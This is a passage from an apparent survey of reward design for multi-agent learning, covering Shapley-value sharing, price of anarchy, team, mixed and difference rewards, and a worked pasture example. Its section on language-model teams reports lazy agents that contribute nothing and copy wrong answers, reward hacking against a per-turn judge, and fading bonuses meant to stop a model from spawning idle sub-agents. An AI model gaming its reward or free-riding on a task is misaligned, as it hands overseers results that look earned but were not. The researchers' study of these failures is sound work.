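The theorem does not rule out other sharing rules when the designer knows the system's structure. Marden and Wierman considered sensors that each watch one sector and have a fixed probability of detecting an event there. Splitting a sector's value in proportion to those probabilities guarantees an equilibrium without Shapley values. In their proof, the sensors choose sectors in order of detection probability, and no sensor can later gain by changing its choice.

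Such shortcuts matter because computing the Shapley value requires the resource's value for every subset of its users, and twenty users have more than a million subsets. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also proved that the same class of rules can take the form of weighted marginal contributions, which need only two evaluations of a value function, one with the agent and one without it. With this form, the designer has less control over how close the total reward comes to the value produced.

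*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) makes a similar compromise for teams in which a planning agent directs several workers. Computing exact credit for every agent is intractable there, so the method masks one worker's part of a completed run and credits that worker with the resulting change in the accuracy reward. This substitute for the Shapley value takes less computation but can give quite different numbers. In the two-agent example, removing one agent at a time from B credits them with 9 and 5 instead of their Shapley values of 7 and 3.

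### Why the optimum cannot always be stable

The Shapley value restored an equilibrium in the example but did not make the optimum stable. The same problem occurs in a simpler case, where two identical agents each choose one of two sites. The large site produces 1 and the small site 0.4, and a second agent at the same site adds nothing. Covering both sites is optimal and gives a G of 1.4. Under equal shares, an agent that joins the other at the large site receives 0.5, more than the 0.4 it would earn alone at the small one. Both agents therefore go to the large site, and G is 1, about 71% of the optimum. The Shapley value divides the reward the same way because the agents are interchangeable.

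More agents make this worse. If ten agents choose among one site worth 1 and nine sites each worth slightly less than 0.1, all ten go to the large site, where each receives 0.1. G is then 1, whereas one agent at each site would make it almost 1.9.

In *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control* (2009), Marden and Wierman proved that budget-balanced rewards cannot guarantee that the optimum is an equilibrium. Their fuller theorem, in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* (2013), covers sharing rules that are local, scalable and budget-balanced. Under a local rule, an agent's reward depends only on the resources it uses and on who else uses them. A designer can apply a scalable rule unchanged when the resources or the agents' options change. No rule with all three properties can guarantee that the optimum is an equilibrium, and any that guarantees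 a pure equilibrium requires computing a Shapley value.

The two sites show why a scalable rule can't guarantee the optimum. Any rule must divide the large site's value of 1 between two users, so at least one of them receives 0.5 or more. Suppose that this agent can use either site, while the other can use only the large one. The optimum then requires the agent with a choice to take the small site for 0.4, but it gets more by staying at the large site. A designer who knew the agents' options in advance could give the other agent the larger share. A scalable rule, however, has to be fixed before the options are known, and any fixed division will fail to produce the optimum for some options.

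Dropping any of the conditions may avoid the limits. Marden and Wierman (2013) kept the game's potential structure but let rewards depend on an added underlying state, and showed that this overcomes both limits. Another option is to give up budget balance. A company that owns all the agents can do this freely, but the twenty shepherds might object because someone would have to cover any deficit.

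### Marginal contribution

If budget balance is not required, the designer can reward each agent with its marginal contribution, which is the resource's value with the agent minus its value without it. In the two-agent table, both agents then settle at B, where G is 10. Their rewards there total 14, more than the value of 10, whereas at A they would total 2, less than the value of 6. The potential is now G itself, so the optimum is always an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1. With the large and small sites, a second agent at the large site receives nothing and prefers the 0.4 at the small one, so the agents cover both.

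However, bad equilibria can remain. Suppose there are three sites, X, Y and Z, where X and Y are worth 1 each and Z is worth nothing. Agent 1 can cover X or Y, and agent 2 can cover X or Z. G reaches its maximum of 2 when agent 1 covers Y and agent 2 covers X. But if agent 1 is at X and agent 2 is at Z, neither gains by moving. Agent 1 earns 1 and would earn the same at Y, while agent 2 earns nothing and would also earn nothing at X, because agent 1 already covers it. This is therefore an equilibrium, with a G of 1, half the optimum.

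The result does not depend on the ties. If Y is worth 0.99 and Z is worth 0.01, both agents strictly prefer to stay where they are, even though G is 1.01 and could be 1.99.

Problems like these, where one agent can obtain a site's whole value, are called coverage problems. In *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) proved that the worst case for these problems is half the optimum when agents are rewarded with their marginal contributions. They also noted that rewarding every agent with G itself gives the same worst case.

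Splitting each site's reward equally among its users would have solved the problem of the three sites. Agent 2 would move to X for a reward of 0.5, agent 1's reward would fall to 0.5, and agent 1 would leave for Y. The two cases show that agents crowd together when the reward for joining an occupied site is too high, but when that reward is zero, an agent that could go elsewhere has no reason to make room for one that can't.

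### Choosing the rule by linear program

The payment for joining an occupied site can also lie between these extremes. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) shows how to choose it for resources whose value depends only on the number of users. Suppose a resource with j users produces v × w(j), where v is its importance and w is a function common to all resources, and each user receives v × f(j). The designer knows w and the maximum number of agents, n, but not which resources or options the agents will have. The designer chooses f(1), …, f(n) to make the price of anarchy across all systems of this kind as high as possible.

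To see how, take any such system and compare an equilibrium with the optimum. For each resource, let p be the number of agents that use it only at the equilibrium, q the number that use it only at the optimum, and x the number that use it at both. The method is to find the payments f and the smallest number μ that satisfy

w(q + x) − μ w(p + x) + p f(p + x) − q f(p + x + 1) ≤ 0

for all whole numbers p, q and x that add up to between 1 and n, with w(0) and any payment outside the range 1 to n set to zero. Now multiply each resource's inequality by its importance v and add them up. The first terms add up to G at the optimum, and the second terms to μ times G at the equilibrium. The remaining terms add up to the agents' total reward at the equilibrium minus the total they would receive if each of them, alone, switched to its part of the optimum. At an equilibrium this difference cannot be negative,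 since no agent gains by switching. G at the optimum is therefore at most μ times G at the equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is at least 1/μ.

Paccagnan and colleagues proved that the bound is exact, meaning that some system attains it. Since the inequalities are linear in μ and the payments, standard software can solve the problem. It has n + 1 unknowns, and its number of constraints grows with n², regardless of how many resources or options there are.

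The case of two agents and a coverage problem can be solved by hand. With f(1) = 1, the constraints that matter are μ ≥ 2 − f(2), from a site that one agent uses at the equilibrium and the other at the optimum, and μ ≥ 1 + f(2), from a site that both use at the equilibrium and only one at the optimum. These correspond to the two failures described above. The smallest μ that satisfies both is 1.5, at f(2) = 0.5, so equal shares are the best rule for two agents and give a price of anarchy of 2/3.

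With more agents, they are not. The next table gives each user's payment at a site worth 1 when up to ten agents can use it. Ramaswamy and colleagues list the optimal rule's payments, and their formulas give the ratios in the last two columns. Gairing had derived the rule earlier by another method.

| Rule | 1 user | 2 users | 3 users | 5 users | 10 users | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
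|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Equal shares | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Best worst case | 1 | 0.418 | 0.254 | 0.139 | 0.065 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The optimal rule distributes only 0.84 of what the site produces when there are two users, and 0.65 when there are ten. As the number of agents grows, its price of anarchy approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, while the price of anarchy under equal shares falls to 0.5. No fast algorithm can guarantee a central planner more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Well-chosen local rewards therefore do as well in the worst case as the best practical form of central control, provided that the agents reach an equilibrium.

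A designer relying on the smoothness argument from the previous section would have chosen the wrong rule. The argument applies only to rewards that add up to no more than G, and Paccagnan and colleagues showed that using it to choose among these always leads to equal shares. For coverage, it cannot prove a bound above 0.5 for any rule, although the optimal rule's true bound is 0.632.

The reward rule that is optimal in the worst case also did better than equal shares and marginal contributions on random problems. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, tested the three rules on 100,000 problems in which ten vehicles each chose between two targets and had an 80% chance of acquiring the one they chose. They found each problem's worst equilibrium by exhaustive search and compared its value with the optimum. The lowest ratio was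 0.80 with the optimal rule, 0.74 with equal shares and 0.72 with marginal contributions, all above the theoretical minimums of 0.69, 0.57 and 0.56. For any threshold up to 0.95, the optimal rule also had the smallest fraction of problems with ratios below it.

### How far the guarantee extends

Coverage is an extreme case because a second user adds nothing, whereas in many systems a second user adds something, but less than the first. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, proved that the best rule for such diminishing returns has a price of anarchy of 1 − c/e. The number c, called the curvature, is 1 minus the ratio of the last user's added value to the first user's. For coverage, c is 1. If the last user still adds half as much as the first, c is 0.5 and the guarantee rises to about 0.82. A designer who doesn't know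 the curvature can use the rule for c = 1 and still be guaranteed at least 0.632. The result assumes that an extra user never lowers a resource's total value, so it doesn't apply to the pasture, where each animal beyond 80 lowers the total.

When users add more value together than apart, equal shares are again optimal, but the guarantee is weak. Paccagnan and Marden proved that it is n/w(n), with w(1) set to 1. Suppose j agents at a site produce j² times its value. Ten agents are each alone at a site worth 1, and a common site, also worth 1 to a lone user, is empty. All ten would produce 100 there, but no agent gains by moving first, so G stays at 10. No payment based on the number of users can prevent this, because the first agent to move would be alone at the new site, just as it was at the old one.

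The rules also require each agent's reward to depend on how many others are at its resource. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, studied what happens when an agent's reward can depend only on the agents it observes. In coverage problems, the best possible guarantee falls from 0.632 to at most 0.5 if even one agent cannot observe one of the others. If κ of the n agents observe only themselves, it falls to the larger of 1/(1 + κ) and 1/n, so three such agents among twenty reduce it to 0.25. Marginal-contribution rewards achieve this bound as long as other agents can observe at least one of the κ. They also keep the guarantee at 0.5 if, in every pair of agents, at least one observes the other.

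The loss occurs only in cases like coverage. When users add more value together, Singh and Brown found that observing others doesn't change the best guarantee, and a payment that doesn't depend on the number of users achieves it. For intermediate cases they have only numerical results, which suggest that the rule designed for full information remains close to optimal after some links fail. Their results cover only pure equilibria, except where users add more value together, and some combinations of rule and network may have no pure equilibrium.

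### Trading the best equilibrium against the worst

In the table of rules for ten agents, the rule with the best worst case also has a price of stability of only 0.63, so in some systems even its best equilibrium achieves only about 63% of the optimal value. Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that, in coverage problems, all local rules of this kind whose rewards never rise with the number of users face a trade-off between their best and worst equilibria. If the price of stability is 1, the price of anarchy is at most 0.5. If the price of anarchy is 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) and there are many agents, the price of stability is also at most 1 − 1/e.

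With two agents, let f(2) be the reward each receives when both use a site worth 1, where f(2) is between 0 and 0.5. Increasing f(2) raises the price of anarchy, 1/(2 − f(2)), but lowers the price of stability, 1/(1 + f(2)). At f(2) = 0.25, they are 0.57 and 0.80. The right choice of f(2) depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms tend towards the equilibrium with the highest potential, which is the optimum when each agent's reward is its marginal contribution. If agents may stop at any equilibrium, the rule with the best worst case is safer.

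With one more piece of information, a designer does not have to choose between the two rules. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent compare the values of two sites. The first is the best site among its own options that no other agent covers. The second is the best uncovered site that the group could reach through a chain of moves, in which the agent takes another agent's site, that agent takes a third agent's site, and so on. If the first site is worth at least as much as the second, the agent receives its marginal contribution. Otherwise, it receives the reward given by the rule with the best worst case.

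In the problem with sites X, Y and Z, agent 2 is at the worthless site Z and cannot move directly to any uncovered site of value. But if it took X, agent 1 could move to Y, which is worth 1. Agent 2 therefore receives the larger reward for joining X and moves there. Agent 1 can move directly to Y, so it receives only its marginal contribution, which is now 0 at X and 1 at Y, and it moves to Y. In the problem with one large and one small site, neither agent needs a chain of moves to reach the best uncovered site, so both always receive their marginal contributions and they spread out.

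Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that this combined rule always has an equilibrium, with a price of stability of 1 and the same price of anarchy as the best local rule. Agents need to know about more than their own sites, so the system must pass some information between them. Whether less information would be enough is an open question.

### From a single choice to a sequence

These theorems apply to games in which agents choose once and the value at each resource depends only on who is there at the time. They describe how good an equilibrium is but do not show that learning agents will reach one. In a potential game, agents that take turns choosing their best response reach an equilibrium, often quickly. In a simulation by Paccagnan and Marden, 100 storage nodes each chose up to five data items to keep, and they settled within eleven rounds in all 100,000 runs. But each node knew the reward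 each option would give, while an independent learner knows only the rewards it has received. In 2008 Marden and Wierman cited learning algorithms that reach an equilibrium when agents are interchangeable, but left open the case where agents differ.

Learners also tend to change their behaviour at the same time, but a potential guarantees progress only when one agent changes at a time. In the previous section, a large population of fast learners switched back and forth between two identical roads every round, even though the roads form a potential game.

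When agents make a sequence of decisions, no rule for dividing each step's gain among that step's users accounts for lasting damage, such as damage from overgrazing. Even if the shares formed a potential game in every state, the potential for a single step would leave out each action's effect on the next state. The designer would have to divide the long-run return instead of each step's value, and would usually have to estimate that return while the agents were still learning.

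Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, took this approach for teams in which the designer controls only some of the members. Instead of computing Shapley values directly, they required each agent's estimate of its future reward to satisfy the properties that define the Shapley value. One of these, called efficiency, is budget balance applied to returns: the individual values must add up to the team's value. It leads to the following reward for agent i at time t:

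rᵢ = R − Σ [ Vⱼ(s) − γ Vⱼ(s′) ]

Here R is the team's reward for the step, s and s′ are the states before and after it, Vⱼ is agent j's estimated value, and the sum covers all agents except i. Agent i receives the part of the team's reward that the other agents' estimates do not account for. The division is wrong when those estimates are wrong, as they are early in training.

Wang and colleagues proved that their conditions recover the Shapley value in sequential team problems. This result determines how the agents divide the return, but unlike the bounds for single choices, it does not limit how poor an equilibrium can be. In experiments on adapted versions of two standard benchmarks, agents trained with the method learned faster than those trained with the algorithms it was built on, and worked better with unfamiliar teammates. In some settings, the agents did even better without the efficiency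 condition.

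## Giving every agent the team reward, alone or mixed with its own

The designer can remove the conflict between L and G more directly by replacing every agent's L with the team reward, which is either G itself or an equal share, G/N, where N is the number of agents. The team reward is factored in any system, and the optimum is always an equilibrium, because no agent can raise G above its maximum.

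In the pasture, adding the fifth animal raises its owner's reward by 925 under L, but lowers it by 215 under G and by 215/20 = 10.75 under G/N. The loss is smaller under G/N, but the best action is the same as under G. G/N is also budget-balanced, but the previous section's limit on local budget-balanced rules does not apply to it, because it depends on the whole system and not only on the resources an agent uses.

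Every pure equilibrium of the pasture is optimal under the team reward, because some agent can raise G by adding an animal when there are fewer than 80, or by removing one when there are more. Other systems can still settle in a suboptimal equilibrium, as the two agents at sites X and Z did. The team reward doesn't determine how many animals each agent grazes. Thirteen agents with six animals, one with two and six with none produce the same 80,000 as twenty agents with four each.

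### Why agents learn slowly from it

The team reward, G, can work well. Twenty Q-learners trained on it came within 1% of the pasture's optimum. But Mannion and colleagues point out that it gives all agents the same signal, whether or not their own actions helped. Each agent has to work out the effect of its own action from a reward that also depends on everyone else's.

A rough calculation for the pasture shows how hard this is. While agents choose at random, the number of animals each one grazes has a variance of 4, so the total for the other nineteen has a standard deviation of about 8.7 animals. As long as the pasture has room, this variation gives G a standard deviation of about 8,700 between episodes, while one more animal from the agent itself changes G by 1,000. The agent must try each of two neighbouring actions about 610 times for the difference between their average rewards to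 be twice its standard error. Under L, it would need to try each only once, because below capacity its reward doesn't depend on the other agents.

Dividing G by N does not help, since it shrinks the signal and the noise equally. More agents make the problem worse. With 200 agents on a pasture ten times as large, each action would need about 6,400 trials. Learnability measures how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own action compared with the actions of others. G has low learnability in the pasture, though it is factored everywhere, whereas L has high learnability but stops being factored at capacity.

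Low learnability also makes it easy for an agent to do nothing. If the other nineteen agents graze 76 animals, an agent that grazes none receives a team reward of 76,000, only 5% less than the 80,000 it would receive if it grazed four. An agent that contributes little but shares in the others' results is called a lazy agent. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) describes how a lazy agent also makes it harder for its teammates to learn which choices are good, because an agent that chooses well may still receive a low reward when a lazy agent has made the whole system worse.

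Under an exact team reward, a lazy agent whose work would raise G would get more reward by working, so its laziness is a failure of learning, not of incentives. It becomes an incentive problem when effort has a drawback for the agent that G leaves out. Idleness is harmful when nobody else can do the idle agent's part. The six agents with no animals in the example above did the pasture no harm, because others filled their places.

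### How the number of agents raises the cost

The pasture calculation assumes learners that treat each other as noise. A cleverer algorithm could coordinate the agents' experiments, but Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that any algorithm that learns only from the team reward faces a limit. Their proof uses a very simple problem. Each of n agents chooses once between two actions, one of which earns a local reward of 1 and the other 0. The algorithm sees only the average of these rewards. To come within 0.05 of the best average, it needs at least

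m ≥ (0.32 n − 1.39) ÷ ln(n + 1)

trials in the worst case, where a trial is one joint action and the reward that follows.

The proof relies on how little the algorithm can learn from the average, which can take only n + 1 values. Over m trials, the algorithm can see at most (n + 1)ᵐ different sequences of rewards, so a deterministic algorithm can end with at most that many policies. Suppose a coin toss decides which action is right for each agent. Any one policy is then right for about half the agents, and the probability that it is right for at least 90% of them is at most exp(−0.32n). Unless m is large enough, the algorithm's possible final policies probably do not include a good one. Bagnell and Ng extend the argument to algorithms that randomise.

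Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound grows in proportion to the number of agents. It is about 46 trials for 1,000 agents and 347 for 10,000. Bagnell and Ng suggest that a city with 100,000 traffic lights might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience, but their formula guarantees only that it needs at least about 2,800. For twenty agents, the formula gives fewer than two trials, so it is almost uninformative for small teams. It is also a worst-case result, so a system in which many joint actions are nearly optimal could be much easier to learn.

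If the algorithm had access to the local rewards, a single trial would be enough, since a reward of 0 would identify each agent that should switch. For problems with several steps, Bagnell and Ng proved that the number of trials needs to grow only logarithmically with n. This result assumes that each agent's next state depends on a limited number of neighbours, that the algorithm is told which agents these are, and that exploration covers every local situation often enough.

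The algorithm in this second theorem uses the local rewards to estimate a model of the whole system, then looks for the policy with the highest total reward, which can take a great deal of computation. The theorem therefore supports using local rewards to speed up learning when a designer can measure them, but it does not support training each agent on L.

Bagnell and Ng also tested the simpler approach of training agents directly on local rewards. Their agents decided when to reboot machines in a simulated ring of computers, where a failure makes neighbouring machines more likely to fail. Under the team reward, the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, but under local rewards it stayed about the same up to more than 100 agents. Training on local rewards is not guaranteed to reach the joint optimum, but L and G conflict much less here than in the pasture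 because keeping one's own machine running also helps the neighbours.

### Mixing the two rewards

A designer can try to get some of the advantages of both by rewarding each agent with L + wG, where the weight w sets how much the team reward counts. Setting w = 1 does not stop overgrazing, because a fifth animal still raises its owner's reward by 925 − 215 = 710. To remove this gain, w must be at least 925/215, or about 4.3.

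The table shows how each weight affects the pasture's pure equilibria. The last column repeats the earlier calculation of how many times an agent must try each of two neighbouring actions, during random play, to detect the effect of one more animal.

| Reward | Animals at equilibrium | G | Share of optimum | Trials per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L alone | 120 | 48,000 | 0.600 | 1 |
| L + G | 96 | 72,960 | 0.912 | 150 |
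| L + 2G | 87 | 77,865 | 0.973 | 270 |
| L + 3G | 83 | 79,265 | 0.991 | 340 |
| L + 4G | 81 | 79,785 | 0.997 | 390 |
| L + 5G | 80 | 80,000 | 1.000 | 420 |
| G alone | 80 | 80,000 | 1.000 | 610 |

A weight of 1 recovers 78% of the loss and needs a quarter of the trials that G alone does. Raising the weight to 5 recovers the rest but loses much of the reduction in trials. A fairly small weight may be the better choice if the designer can accept a G slightly below the maximum.

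Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, studied the smallest weight that makes some optimum an equilibrium, and called it the selfishness level. The weight an optimum needs is the largest ratio of an agent's gain to the resulting loss in G, among all changes of action by a single agent that would raise its own reward. In the pasture, the optimum with four animals each needs the smallest weight, so it sets the selfishness level. Its largest ratio comes from adding one animal. Adding two gives 1,820/460, or about 4.0.

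The weight needed varies greatly between games, and the price of anarchy does not predict it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 1 and lowers the total by 3, so a weight of 1/3 is enough. Yet that game's price of anarchy is 0.33, far worse than the pasture's 0.6. Apt and Schäfer proved that a game can combine any positive selfishness level with any degree of inefficiency at its best equilibrium.

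In the public goods game, the price of anarchy can even improve while the selfishness level gets worse. Each of twenty agents decides how much of its money to pay into a pot, and the game multiplies the pot by c and divides it equally. No agent pays anything at equilibrium, although everyone would be better off if all paid. With c = 2, the price of anarchy is 0.5 and the selfishness level is 0.9. With c = 1.2, the price of anarchy improves to 0.83, but the selfishness level rises to 4.7. When cooperation produces only a small surplus, selfishness does little damage, but G needs more weight before an agent will contribute.

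In some games, no weight is large enough to make the optimum an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer found an infinite selfishness level for their version of the tragedy of the commons, in which agents can choose any amount on a continuous scale. Near a smooth optimum, an agent that slightly increases its use gains in proportion to the increase, but reduces G only in proportion to the square of the increase. The ratio of gain to loss therefore grows without limit as the increase gets smaller. This doesn't happen in the pasture example because animals come in whole numbers and G starts to fall sharply at capacity. In a continuous version, a designer could use a large w to bring the agents close to the optimum, but never exactly to it.

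Even a weight that looks modest can also leave little of an agent's reward local. If the mixed rewards have to add up to G, each agent receives a fraction 1/(1 + wN) of its own L, and the rest of G is split equally. With twenty agents, that fraction is about 1% when w = 4.3 and about 5% when w = 1. This makes no difference to a company that uses the rewards only for training, but twenty shepherds paid this way would have to pool almost all their income.

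### Seven rewards for routing packets

Designers of larger systems usually can't calculate w, because that requires knowing the game. Mao and colleagues instead compared several mixes by experiment in simulated computer networks. Each agent was a router that divided its incoming traffic among several paths. The goal was to keep the busiest link as lightly loaded as possible, so the team reward was 1 minus that link's utilisation, the fraction of its capacity in use.

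Mao and colleagues defined two local rewards in the same way but over fewer links. The direct reward covered only the links attached to the router, while the basin reward covered every link that the router's traffic could reach. Two fixed mixes each added one local reward to the team reward with equal weight. Two fading mixes started from the same sums but gradually reduced the weight of the local reward during training. They trained agents on each of the seven rewards ten times on each of three networks. In each cell below, the first number is how many of the ten runs converged, and the second is the average utilisation of the busiest link, where lower is better.

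| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network | Runs converged, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 3; 0.767 | 3; 0.733 | 1; 0.800 | 7 |
| Direct | 5; 0.800 | 4; 0.725 | 3; 0.750 | 12 |
| Basin | 5; 0.740 | 5; 0.620 | 2; 0.700 | 12 |
| Team + direct | 6; 0.767 | 5; 0.640 | 5; 0.720 | 16 |
| Team + basin | 8; 0.750 | 9; 0.678 | 3; 0.733 | 20 |
| Team + fading direct | 7; 0.700 | 7; 0.671 | 6; 0.733 | 20 |
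| Team + fading basin | 9; 0.729 | 9; 0.725 | 5; 0.650 | 23 |

The team reward converged least often on every network, even though it was the only one of the seven rewards that matched the goal exactly. Adding a local reward helped a lot. The difference between 7 converged runs and 20 or more is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few runs.

On the simple network, in most of the runs that failed under the direct reward, the most or least loaded link was one of two links beyond the nearest router. The direct reward did not include these links, so the agents had no reason to balance the traffic on them. Both the team reward and the basin reward included them.

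The evidence for fading is weaker. Fading raised the number of converged runs in five of the six comparisons with a fixed mix and left it unchanged in the other. The total gain was small, at four runs in thirty for the direct reward and three in thirty for the basin reward. The busiest link's load fell in three comparisons and rose in three. On the moderate network, the best result for that load came from the basin reward without any team reward.

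Fading also makes training harder to set up. The agents learned partly from stored past experience, and stored rewards go out of date when the weight changes. Results were therefore sensitive to how much experience the agents stored and how quickly the weight fell. For this reason, Mao and colleagues recommended the fixed mixes, although they considered the fading ones best overall. They called their experiments preliminary and reported that other techniques, which they did not describe, could bring convergence close to 100% on all three networks. When the team reward gives poor results, the learning algorithm may therefore need to change as well as the reward.

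Fading starts training with an easily learned reward and ends with the designer's real goal. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used a similar schedule for Kimi K2.5, a language model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the directing agent's reward combined the task result with two bonuses, one for getting work done faster in parallel and one for having the sub-agents finish. The bonuses encouraged the model to try delegating work. Their weights then fell to zero so that the model could not keep earning them by starting sub-agents that did nothing useful. Moonshot has not published the exact schedule or enough comparisons to show how much the fading helped. Zhang found that designers had set the weights by hand for every mixed reward in the survey.

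### Lazy agents in language-model teams

Lazy agents have also appeared in teams of language models trained on a shared reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, in which two agents take turns working on a math problem. A planning agent breaks the problem down and checks progress, and a reasoning agent is supposed to do the calculations. Both use the same underlying model with different instructions. The only reward is for the final answer, and training applies it equally to every turn.

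In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planning agent accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, so it calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent returned a blank response and, when asked to finish, copied the planning agent's wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured this behaviour by blocking the model's attention to everything an agent had written in one turn and recording how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. A small change meant the turn had contributed little. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planning agent's grew.

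On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after it. When the researchers added instructions not to give trivial responses, the trained system scored 75.6%. These scores differ by only three to six problems, so the measurements of influence are better evidence of laziness. Over seven sets of problems, ReMA training raised the average score from 50.2% to 52.0%, but training a single agent raised it to 55.1%.

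Zhang and colleagues identified another cause besides the shared reward. ReMA's training objective divides each run's contribution by its number of turns, to stop long runs from dominating. If two runs both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn in the shorter run has twice as much effect on the model, provided the turns are otherwise alike. In the first twenty training steps, runs with a lazy agent had fewer turns on average than the others, so dividing by the number of turns gave successful lazy runs extra reinforcement.

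This explanation is less complete than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They state that the objective also penalises short runs less when the answer is wrong, but their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by fewer turns makes the penalty per turn larger too. The bias towards short runs should therefore depend on how often the agents succeed.

Their experiments nevertheless support removing the division. Their revised system dropped it, rewarded turns that influenced later ones, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. This system scored 78.4% on MATH500 in the comparison with ReMA and averaged 58.4% over the seven sets. When they restored the division and kept the other changes, the score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.3% to 47.9%. When they instead removed the reward for influence, it fell to 45.3%. Both changes therefore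 seem to improve accuracy, although these tests did not measure laziness. The reward for influence is related to the counterfactual credit in the next section.

Scoring each turn separately did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues added a reward from a second model that judged the quality of each turn, training collapsed after only 30 steps. They blamed reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well.

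Longer tasks are likely to make a shared reward harder to learn from, because agents must judge more decisions from a single result. The survey that describes Kimi K2.5 makes this argument without estimating how fast the difficulty grows with task length. It notes that most academic experiments train on runs of up to about 100 decisions, while Moonshot reports up to 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5. Research on the problem has concentrated on single agents. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counted 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, for working out which parts of a language model's behaviour deserve credit for a result, and only four were designed for several agents.

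## Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

The team reward gives agents the right incentives, but most of its variation comes from what the other agents do. A difference reward removes much of that variation by subtracting the value G would have had without the agent's own action:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

z is the joint action, z₋ᵢ contains the actions of every agent except i, and cᵢ is a default action that the designer picks for agent i, often being absent. The subtracted term is a counterfactual, meaning the value of a joint action that did not occur. It keeps the other agents' actions fixed, so it leaves out how they would have reacted to the change. This definition works for any G, and the marginal contributions described earlier are the special case in which G is a sum over separate resources.

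The proof that D is factored takes two lines. Suppose agent i switches from action a to action b while the others keep theirs:

D(b) − D(a) = [G(z₋ᵢ, b) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)] − [G(z₋ᵢ, a) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)]
= G(z₋ᵢ, b) − G(z₋ᵢ, a)

The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so when agent i changes its action, D changes by exactly as much as G. G is therefore a potential for the game, and D has the same equilibria as the team reward.

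Suppose all twenty agents in the pasture graze four animals each and the default is absence. Without one agent, the remaining 76 animals would gain 76,000, so each agent's D is 4,000. If one agent adds a fifth animal, G falls by 215 to 79,785, and that agent's D falls by the same amount to 3,785, so its reward reflects the whole loss it caused.

Like marginal contributions, difference rewards do not generally add up to G. When each of the twenty agents grazes six animals, G is 48,000, and removing any one agent would raise it to 55,860. Each agent's D is therefore −7,860, and the twenty rewards total −157,200.

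### Why subtraction makes learning easier

A designer could subtract any quantity that does not depend on the agent's action and the reward would stay factored. The counterfactual is a good choice because it usually moves with G when the other agents change their behaviour. Wolpert and Tumer measure the benefit with a ratio:

learnability = average size of the change in reward when only agent i's action changes ÷ average size of the change when only the others' actions change

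When an agent has three animals and the other nineteen have 57 between them, their average under random play, replacing the agent's action with a random one changes G by about 1,700 on average. Replacing everyone else's changes it by about 7,000, so the learnability of G is about 0.25. The learnability of D has the same numerator but a denominator close to zero, because below capacity D is 1,000 for each of the agent's own animals, whatever the others do. D is identical to L there, and just as easy to learn from.

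Above capacity, D differs from L and becomes noisier, but other agents' actions still affect it less than they affect G. When every agent has five animals, one more animal lowers G by 815, whoever adds it. It also lowers an agent's D by 815 if that agent adds it, but by only 150 if another agent does.

Subtraction does not help in every system. If C is the counterfactual term, the variance that the other agents cause in D is

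Var(G − C) = Var(G) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(G, C)

This is lower than Var(G) only if the covariance is more than half of Var(C). Large systems usually meet this condition, since one agent's action rarely changes how the rest of the system affects G. But if the default action greatly changes how the other agents' actions affect G, subtracting C can add noise.

### A fixed default or an average

Wolpert and Tumer called the version with a fixed default the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, also describe the aristocrat utility, which subtracts an average over all the agent's possible actions:

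AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − Σ p(b) G(z₋ᵢ, b)

where p(b) is the weight on action b and the weights add up to 1. In the pasture, suppose the other agents have 76 animals and all seven actions have equal weight. The average of G over the agent's actions is then 78,475. Grazing four animals earns an aristocrat utility of 1,525, grazing five earns 1,310, and grazing none earns −2,475. The difference between four and five is still 215, but the reward is now positive only for actions that are better than average.

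Tumer and Wolpert report that, under mild approximations, the average gives the highest learnability of any term a designer could subtract. They tested this on a set of measuring devices, each with a fixed error. Each device had an agent that decided whether to include it, and the goal was to bring the average error of the included devices close to zero. With 100 devices, agents did best with the aristocrat utility and poorly with the team reward, and a simple search algorithm fell in between. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility did up to twenty times better than the search. Agents with a fixed default gained no more from the extra devices than random choice did.

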